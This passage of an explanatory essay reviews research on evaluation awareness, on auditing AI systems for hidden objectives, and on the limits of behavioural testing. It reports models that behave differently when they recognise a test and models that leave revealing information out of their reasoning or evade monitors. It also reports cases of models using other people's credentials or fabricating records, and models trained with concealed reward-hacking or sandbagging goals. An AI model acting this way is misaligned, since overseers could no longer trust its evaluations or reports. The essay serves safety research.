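Here $Q$ is the probability that the tester supplies these inputs, given the system's responses along the way, $q(z)$ is how often the set of tests produces the cue $z$, and each $h_i$ is the history up to and including input $o_i$. Neither $Q$ nor $q(z)$ depends on the system's objective. Only the policy could differ between the hypotheses, and the third assumption makes it the same in every tested case. Each possible run therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

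The third assumption, that the two hypotheses agree in every tested case, almost immediately implies that the tested cases can't separate them. Such pairs of hypotheses are also easy to find without any evaluation awareness, because a finite set of tests always leaves out some of the inputs a language model could receive.

Under the second assumption, the hypotheses can predict different answers to the same question. A tester could therefore copy users' questions word for word and still miss the difference between A and D, if D's mark is in a part of the input that the test didn't reproduce.

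The theorem also concerns one fixed set of tests. If the tester adds a question with D's mark and a convincing wrong answer, A and D no longer agree in every tested case, so the theorem no longer applies to them. It would still apply to A and some other rival with a different mark. The theorem therefore supports the claim that every set of tests leaves some rival, though not necessarily the same one each time. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, and doesn't claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour in tests implies deception.

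### How much a cue can change behaviour

A weak cue can produce only a small difference in behaviour. Let $I$ be the information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and ordinary use are equally common. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or group of actions. Santos-Grueiro shows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

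The system's actions can depend on the setting only through what the system observes, so they can't carry more information about the setting than its observations do. A standard inequality then converts that amount of information into a limit on the difference in probabilities.

The formula measures information in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. With 0.02 nats, the difference is at most $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, so a system that chooses the correct answer 88% of the time in tests must choose it at least 68% of the time in ordinary use. The same limit applies if the system's action is to guess whether it is in a test, so it could guess right at most 60% of the time.

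The limit falls slowly as the tester removes cues, because halving the limit requires cutting the information to a quarter. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the tester would have to reduce the information to 0.00005 nats. Once the information reaches 0.5 nats, which is still less than the 0.69 nats needed for perfect recognition, the formula rules out nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

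It is also hard to know how much information the observations carry. The bound requires an upper limit on the information in everything the system observes, including cues that the tester hasn't noticed. Experiments on recognition give only a lower limit. Even if a model identifies tests only 60% of the time, a better method might identify them 90% of the time from the same inputs.

### Guardrails in a gridworld

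Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that each have to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid containing fatal lava. Guardrails surround the bridge across the lava in every test layout but only half the time in ordinary use, although the lava is equally dangerous in both. One agent always avoids the lava. The other tries to minimise its number of steps, and takes the safe path only when it sees enough guardrails. Each agent completed 100,000 episodes in each setting.

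| Agent | Failure rate under test | Failure rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava only when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The test results, nine failures in 100,000 episodes against eight, give no reason to prefer either agent. In use, the second agent failed almost half the time. The guardrails carry about 0.22 nats of information about the setting, so the bound allows a difference of up to 0.66. The true limit is lower. The guardrails are missing in only half of ordinary layouts, so behaviour that depends on them can differ in at most half of the episodes, and the second agent came close to that limit.

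The second agent must have failed in about 97% of the layouts without guardrails, so removing the guardrails from even one test would very probably have exposed it. The simulation also can't show how often real systems behave this way, because Santos-Grueiro wrote the agents' rules. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that can't find its way without the guardrails. Its failures would come from a lack of skill, not a different objective, but the original tests wouldn't have revealed them either.

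Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give different harmless responses depending on whether its instructions mentioned a test. This shows that current systems can behave this way, but not how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025. They showed nine leading language models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools to do a job.

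Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and a different collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 ordinary ones. They asked each of twelve models up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

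With scores this high, a system that acted on its recognition of tests could behave very differently in tests and in ordinary use. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, at some threshold, the model flags at least 53 percentage points more of the real tests than of the ordinary transcripts. This is because the AUROC can be at most $1-(1-V)^2/2$ if the gap between those two shares never exceeds $V$ at any threshold.

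Part of the score may reflect how the researchers assembled the collection. Agentic tasks made up 24% of the test transcripts but 44% of the ordinary ones. A rule that called every chat a test and every agentic task ordinary would have an AUROC of about 0.60 from task type alone. Li and colleagues also found that models rated ordinary conversations written by Claude models as less like tests than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

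The method assumes that the question doesn't change the answer and that the models answer honestly. A question that mentions testing may make every transcript look more like a test. AUROC is unaffected if this happens equally to test and ordinary-use transcripts, but not if it happens more to some than to others. Nobody has tested the honesty assumption. Li and colleagues also measure only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted.

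### Recognising a test and acting on it

Other measurements from 2026 cover what models do unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos Preview, and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses those for Claude Mythos 5.2. Forkast reports a figure from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen.

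| System | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Test transcripts in which internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Samples that showed awareness of a test | 41.1% |
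| Six models in OpenAI's study, under test | Cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models, in ordinary use | Cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The rows count different things, so they don't show which system is most aware. Comparisons that use one method are more informative. On Anthropic's measure, the rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to correct the other test results.

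A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic reported in a system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often tell them from ordinary use without saying so. A fall in such remarks could therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or only that it mentions them less. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined.

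A model may also mention a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects on behaviour for Claude Opus 4.8, though it considered the trend worth watching.

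In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed that the reverse can also happen. They studied models trained to do something harmless, adding type hints (optional labels in computer code) more often in settings that resembled tests. When they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, the model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in those settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points.

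The OpenAI study measured behaviour as well as remarks. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often the six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A developer who relied on the test would have underestimated how well the models behaved in ordinary use.

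The explanation may be that the models tried to work out what the test was measuring and often got it wrong. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, a model might mistake a genuine warning for an attack and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

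OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Only oversight gaming makes the result misleading, so a count of metagaming alone doesn't show how many results are misleading.

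Testers can still get some evidence if the system sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose it behaves like A when it recognises a test and like B when it doesn't, and it recognises 80% of tests. On pairs with a convincing wrong answer, it would choose the correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73, compared with 0.88 for A. A few hundred such tests would reliably distinguish it from A. The system could reduce the difference by treating every doubtful case as a test, but it would then also behave like A in doubtful cases of ordinary use.

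### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make tests resemble ordinary use so closely that the system has no cue to tell them apart. The bound shows why this can work. But testers have to find the cues first, and they may overlook some that the system can detect. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. Even if a test starts from real conversations, the system can still recognise it from inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies.

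Another OpenAI method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Most of the text then comes from ordinary use, but an earlier model wrote the other replies. When Li and colleagues tested this approach, the scores still varied with which earlier model had written those replies, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, but a developer can't do this when a new model has no users yet and there are no closely related models.

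Some situations suggest a test however realistic the details are. For example, an easy opportunity to steal money might occur in one ordinary conversation in 100,000 but in one test in ten. Even if the system has 1,000 ordinary conversations for every test, the odds are 10 to 1 that a conversation with such an opportunity is a test. To remove this cue, testers would have to make the opportunity roughly as rare in tests as in ordinary use, and would then need about 100,000 tests to see it once.

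A test can reveal serious faults even if the model can recognise it. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures, and Infobae reports that these agents have found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and fabricated records without telling the user. These faults need attention even if they are more common in tests than in use. A result is harder to interpret when such a test finds no faults. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

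### Evidence from ordinary use

Developers can avoid the difference between tests and use by examining the system's ordinary work. If reviewers found no failures in a random sample of a million conversations, developers could put an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 in a million, assuming the reviewers recognised every failure they saw. If they missed half of them, the limit would be about 6 in a million. Model B's failures are especially hard to catch, because a wrong answer that convinced the grader may also convince the reviewer.

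In a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as one sign of better alignment. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers instruct it to. Halving either the rate of misbehaviour or the share that the monitors catch would halve the number of flags. Monitors that look only at actions may be less affected. Forkast reports that they performed better on Astra than on Sol.

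Evidence from use may also come only after users have been harmed. Because it covers only past use, it can't rule out a mark that first appears later. If developers examine only some conversations, the system may respond to cues that distinguish them from the rest.

### Changing the cue

Testers can also keep the task the same and change only a cue. If the system behaves the same way with and without the cue, its behaviour doesn't depend on that cue, at least in that task. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". For a system like D, the check is very sensitive once the tester has found the mark. When the wrong answer is convincing, adding the mark lowers the correct answer's chance of winning from 0.88 to 0.12. Running 20 trials with the mark and 20 without would almost certainly reveal this difference.

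*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. One version of the prompt began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only the prompt with the extra line would therefore have measured a 46-point improvement between the two versions, twice the 23-point improvement measured without it.

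peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work and the comparison used a single task. The extra line also did more than reveal that the task was a test. By mentioning the agent's behaviour, it hinted at what the test measured, and the OpenAI study suggests that such beliefs can matter more than recognising the test. A tester could try to separate the two effects by adding a line that mentioned a benchmark but gave a different purpose, such as measuring speed.

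A larger study gave ten language models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the researchers told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the difference between the two conditions in how often a model followed the rule ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation came from particular pairings of model and value, so a model that is consistent about one value may not be consistent about another. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

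These checks depend on the tester choosing the right cue and changing nothing else. They also compare one test with another, so a system that recognises both versions as tests may behave the same way in both but differently in ordinary use.

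## Evidence from outside behaviour

When tests can't show which objective a system learned, developers can use other evidence, such as the training data and the numbers the system computes before it answers. This can help only if evidence can favour one of two objectives that predict the same test results.

### Unequal support for equivalent theories

Laudan and Leplin argued in 1991 that even theories with the same empirical consequences may "admit of differing degrees of evidential support" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

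Their main example, which Singh sets out, is again continental drift. The theory implies both that old and young rocks differ in magnetic direction and that every region once had a different climate. Measurements of the rocks support the magnetic hypothesis, which makes continental drift more credible. They therefore also support the climate hypothesis, although it implies nothing about magnetism. A rival hypothesis with the same consequences about climate but no connection to drift would not gain this support.

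Suppose drift starts with a probability of 0.2. The climate hypothesis is certain if drift is true and has a probability of 0.3 otherwise, so its overall probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If the measurements are nine times as probable under drift as without it, the probability of drift rises to 0.69 and that of the climate hypothesis to 0.78.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that a theory may gain no support from a correct prediction. In their example, someone claims that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. In a study, 1,000 boys read it from the age of seven, and nine years later all have reached puberty. The theory predicted this, but we would expect the same of boys who had read no scripture. Model A's long record on the old pairs is likewise no evidence against model B.

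Hypotheses about learned objectives can also gain indirect support. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval led evaluators to accept more wrong programs. Model B is a hypothesis about one particular reward model, so it implies nothing about that experiment. But a wider theory, that training on fallible judgements teaches a system to favour whatever persuades the judge, would lead us to expect both Model B and the experiment's result. The experiment therefore gives Model B some support, even if nobody has tested the reward model with a convincing wrong answer.

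### Objections to the argument

In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki reports Okasha's objection that the argument relies on incompatible principles of confirmation. Support passes up from the magnetic hypothesis to drift, then down from drift to the climate hypothesis. If both steps were always valid, any observation could support any claim. For example, the measurements support half of the "theory" that the old rocks point in a different direction and the Moon is made of cheese. They would therefore support the whole theory, including the claim about the Moon.

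The probability calculation avoids this result because it assumes that the rocks are relevant to climate only through drift, so once we know whether the continents moved, the measurements make no further difference to the climate hypothesis. The combined theory doesn't meet this condition, because if that theory is false but the rocks do point in a different direction, the Moon can't be made of cheese. A shared parent theory is therefore not enough for indirect support, which depends on how the hypotheses are connected.

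John Earman objected in 1993 that Laudan and Leplin don't specify a method of inference, so we can't judge how reliable it would be. Douven and Horsten explain the formal version in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability* (1998). A method is a rule for choosing a hypothesis after any finite series of observations. It is reliable if, in every possible world under consideration, it eventually settles on the true hypothesis. Suppose different hypotheses are true in two possible worlds, but every statement that could count as evidence has the same truth value in both. Any method gives the same answers in both worlds, so it fails in at least one.

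Earman proved that this happens whenever hypotheses about unobservable things have the same observable consequences, provided the language for describing evidence is rich enough. He contrasted such hypotheses with purely observational ones, such as "everyone has a friend" and "someone has no friend", in an infinite population where everybody has a name. Neither implies any particular report about whether two named people are friends, but the complete set of reports would differ depending on which hypothesis was true.

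Douven and Horsten object that Earman used a rich language of evidence for the theorem and a very poor one for the example. If "Ann has a friend" also counts as evidence, the two hypotheses no longer have the same consequences, because only one of them implies it. Douven and Horsten still find a difference between observational and theoretical hypotheses after setting one minimum standard of evidence for both.

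Earman's argument applies directly to a system that maximises $R$ and one that minimises $-R$. If we only observe behaviour, a rule of always inferring the maximiser can't be reliable for both. The rule may still be right most of the time if training rarely produces minimisers, but that is a separate claim about training.

Tulodziecki's own objection concerns theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, explanatory power and coherence with other theories. Many philosophers who believe that science can discover unobservable truths use these virtues to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Tulodziecki points out that two theories can also be equal in their virtues, or each can be stronger on different ones, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weigh them. For instance, model A may be simpler, while model B may fit better with what we know about training on fallible judgements.

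Geologists argued about continental drift for some 60 years of the twentieth century. Drift fitted the magnetic evidence, but opponents thought it conflicted with seismology and the theory of glaciation. Many gave the magnetic findings little weight, and some mocked the researchers as "paleomagicians". The evidence in Laudan and Leplin's example was therefore in dispute for years. Tulodziecki concludes that virtues can sometimes break ties, but that no general argument guarantees that they will.

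These objections don't show that all of a theory's rivals are as well supported as it is. Laudan distinguishes that claim from the much weaker one that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival. For example, a tie between $R$ with a maximiser and $-R$ with a minimiser is no reason to take every possible version of model D seriously.

### Goodman's riddle and model D

Model D has the same form as Goodman's puzzle about "schmelicious" doughnuts, and it looks contrived because its rule has an exception.

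Goodman thought this appearance depends on our vocabulary. Suppose we call an answer "corvincing" if it is correct on an unmarked question or convincing on a marked one, and "convincrect" if it is convincing on an unmarked question or correct on a marked one. Model D now has the simple rule "2 points for a corvincing answer". Model A now has the exception, because it rewards corvincing answers on unmarked questions and convincrect answers on marked ones.

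According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman held that predicates like "schmelicious" seem artificial only because others are "entrenched" in our language. For a neural network, what matters is what its design and training make easy to compute, whatever words people use. A network's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias.

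Inductive bias gives some reason to expect A more often than D. A network that follows D has to assess both correctness and persuasiveness and detect the mark, while one that follows A only has to assess correctness. But a reward model usually starts as a language model that can already detect many phrases and topics, so the extra work may be small. The length of an objective's English description is also a poor guide to how easily a network learns it. "Get the coin" is as short as "go to the end", yet the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end. Razin and colleagues trained two types of reward model on the same sentences, and the two types then ranked paraphrases in opposite ways.

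For any one arbitrary mark, such as the word "heliotrope", D is much less likely than A, because there are many possible marks and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If a tester spreads a 5% probability evenly over 1,000 marks, each version of D has a probability of only 0.005%. The total is still 5%, and ruling out one mark reduces it only to about 4.995%. A developer deciding whether to release the system needs evidence about all versions of D together.

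The training process can provide such evidence about the models $D_d$, which change their scoring when a question quotes news from day $d$ or later. Training data collected before day $d$ contain no genuine news from that day or later, so training can't have directly rewarded a change in response to such news. A network could have learned the date from an instruction or a fictional example, but most dates would have no such source. It is more plausible that the network changes its scoring whenever it meets an event it doesn't recognise. Testers can check this now with news from after the training data ends.

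### Training data, random seeds and retraining

Records of training can also show whether a particular mark had any effect on the training penalty. Suppose graders chose the correct answer on unmarked questions, but on marked ones they chose a convincing wrong answer in 75% of comparisons. On those marked comparisons, model A's average penalty is

$$0.75\times 2.13 + 0.25\times 0.13 = 1.63,$$

while D's is 0.63. Training therefore favours D. If the mark never appears in the data, A and D have the same penalty, and only the network's inductive bias and chance favour one over the other.

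Suppose a developer searches the data for anything that would have rewarded D's change and finds nothing. If such a search would find nothing in 90% of cases when the system follows A and 30% when it follows D, this result triples the odds against D. The probability of D falls from 5% to 1.7%, which is below the 4.8% threshold in the earlier release example, so the developer's decision changes even though the test results are the same. However, the 90% and 30% figures are hard to estimate in practice, because a training set may be too large to read and the relevant pattern may not be obvious.

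Training data alone don't determine what a network learns. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on the same human preferences still differed with the random seed. If a developer trained ten copies with different seeds and five behaved like A and five like D, an eleventh would have even odds of behaving like either. If all ten behaved like A, the developer would have better reason to expect the same of the eleventh, though up to about a quarter of such copies could still behave differently (the 95% upper bound).

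To test whether particular examples caused a behaviour, the developer can retrain without them. Suppose five copies trained on all the data behave like D and five trained without the suspected examples behave like A. If removing the examples had no effect, the chance that all five D-like copies would be in the first group is 1 in 252. Removing the same number of random examples would check whether the change came from having less data. This experiment still needs a behavioural test that separates D from A, so it can explain only changes that testers already know how to trigger.

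### Reading and altering a network

Interpretability researchers study what a network computes between its input and its output. Their basic data are activations, the numbers computed at an intermediate stage. Their methods widen what counts as observable, as Laudan and Leplin expected new instruments to do.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the computation suggested that a feature representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap would probably not have had that effect if the label "Texas" had been wrong.

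An intervention of this kind could make one of the old test pairs separate A from B. A tester could take a correct, convincing answer and alter the network's activations so that the network treats the answer as wrong but still convincing. Under model A, the answer's score would fall from 2 to 0, and its chance of beating a wrong, unconvincing answer would fall from 0.88 to 0.5. Under model B, neither number would change. A tester could also switch on the internal state that goes with D's mark, even if no question with the mark exists yet.

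Both experiments require the tester to know which activations represent correctness or the mark, and to change only those. The resulting activations may also differ from those that a real marked question would produce.

### Auditing games

Researchers test such methods with auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour deliberately trained into a model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing these games in 2025. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective, which meant exploiting flaws in how its answers earned reward, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it.

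Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can repeat the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into models using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to discourage each model from confessing, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

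An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful investigations |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
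| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Without the helper, the same techniques succeeded in about 35% of investigations, no better than ordinary conversation. Tools that used the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they made results slightly worse. The honesty tool was especially misleading because altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

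In one of the hidden behaviours, which has the same form as model D, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, and no tool that used activations helped. When the agent used a tool that had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The tester doesn't always have to guess the mark, because the system may reproduce it in an unusual kind of output.

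In another case, activations helped reveal that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. Ordinary conversation exposed this in one of 16 investigations. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, raised that to eight. The agent found features related to AI governance and then asked the model about AI policy. In both cases, the agent used the tool to form a hypothesis and checked it by asking questions. The autoencoder also found relevant features in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

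Results from other audits are similarly mixed. *Activation Oracles* trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. These models beat the study's other interpretability methods on tests of secret-keeping. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, reports disagreement among its researchers about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the auditors, and warns that suspicious-looking features might have led to false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify the underperforming models in that game.

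*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested whether altering internal features could remove a planted objective. The researchers gave two language models three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Suppressing the features they found reduced the behaviour from 100% to 0%, averaged over the objectives and models. Suppressing them only while a model read the prompt had no effect, so the features seem to matter while it writes. The researchers had found the features in texts that already displayed the objectives, so the result shows that they could control a known behaviour but is weaker evidence that they could have discovered an unknown one.

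In all these experiments, someone knows the right answer, but a developer auditing a new system can't look up which of ten guesses is correct. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training can leave clear traces in a network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

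### Explanations in words

Language models can also explain their own behaviour, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers can read this reasoning for signs of an objective, but it is itself an output, and training can change it without changing the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues did this deliberately when they trained models against confession, teaching them to hide behaviours the models still displayed.

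OpenAI and Anthropic reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 can leave revealing information out of their written reasoning. A suspicious passage is still worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

A tester can learn more by editing a system's written reasoning. Suppose the system writes that it chose an answer because the answer's source was genuine. The tester changes "genuine" to "invented" and has the system continue. If the choice stays the same, the source probably wasn't the reason. If it changes, the written statement affects the choice, though the text may omit other influences.

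Natural language autoencoders try to avoid relying on what a system chooses to write. As Šekrst and Geld explain, one network turns an activation $h$ into a short English description, and another uses only the description to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

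where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. "The model suspects a test" and "the prompt looks artificial" might both allow an accurate reconstruction of the activation if the two usually occur together. Anthropic's measure of test awareness changed as expected when its researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the relevant activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts would respond the same way. They also say that Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text" but in practice looks for recurring themes and checks findings by other means.

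### Circular and independent checks

Whether internal evidence can identify a system's objective depends on how researchers label what they find. Suppose a tester uses only the old pairs to train a classifier that distinguishes correct from wrong answers by the system's activations. Every correct answer in those pairs was also convincing, so the classifier could reach its 99% accuracy by detecting either correctness or persuasiveness. If the tester labels what it detects "correctness" and uses that label as evidence for A over B, the argument is circular, because the label assumes the distinction the tester wants to establish.

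More readings from the same classifier won't remove the doubt about the label, and that doubt limits how far the readings can move the odds. The earlier doubt about what convinces the grader has the same effect.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about auxiliary assumptions in general. Leplin claimed in 1997 that scientists can confirm these assumptions independently. Sarkar (2000), in *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, argues that Leplin is inconsistent because he wants to use only assumptions that fit well with already confirmed theories. Testers would make a similar mistake if they accepted a feature's label only because it fitted the objective they already believed the model had.

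The tester needs to run the classifier on answers that are correct but unpersuasive, or persuasive but incorrect, with labels from a source such as an answer key. If the classifier still detects correctness, the tester has independent evidence that it isn't just detecting persuasiveness. This doesn't show that the system rewards correctness, because a system that follows B could represent which answers are correct without using that information to score them. The tester also has to alter the representation and see whether the score changes.

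Interventions have their own assumptions. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers found the features in a replacement network they had trained to imitate Claude, and matching outputs don't guarantee that the two networks work the same way inside. The researchers then tested their explanation by altering Claude itself, whose answer could have contradicted it. This made the test partly independent of the replacement, though the features still came from it.

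Even a successful intervention may have several explanations. When researchers changed a model's internal description of even numbers from "rewarded" to "penalised", its choices changed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the altered state could be a belief, a representation of instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

The best independent check may be evidence from outside the network. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English-speaking users as if they were Russian. Autoencoder descriptions suggested this explanation, although nothing in the original prompt did. The researchers then found training data in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not. Anyone could inspect the faulty data, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

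No record of a system's activations, its training history or interventions on it can show whether the system is a maximiser or a minimiser. A tester might find that a system computes a number for each option and always picks the option with the lowest. The tester could describe these numbers as penalties that the system minimises, or reverse their signs and describe them as rewards that it maximises. Both descriptions fit the same evidence.
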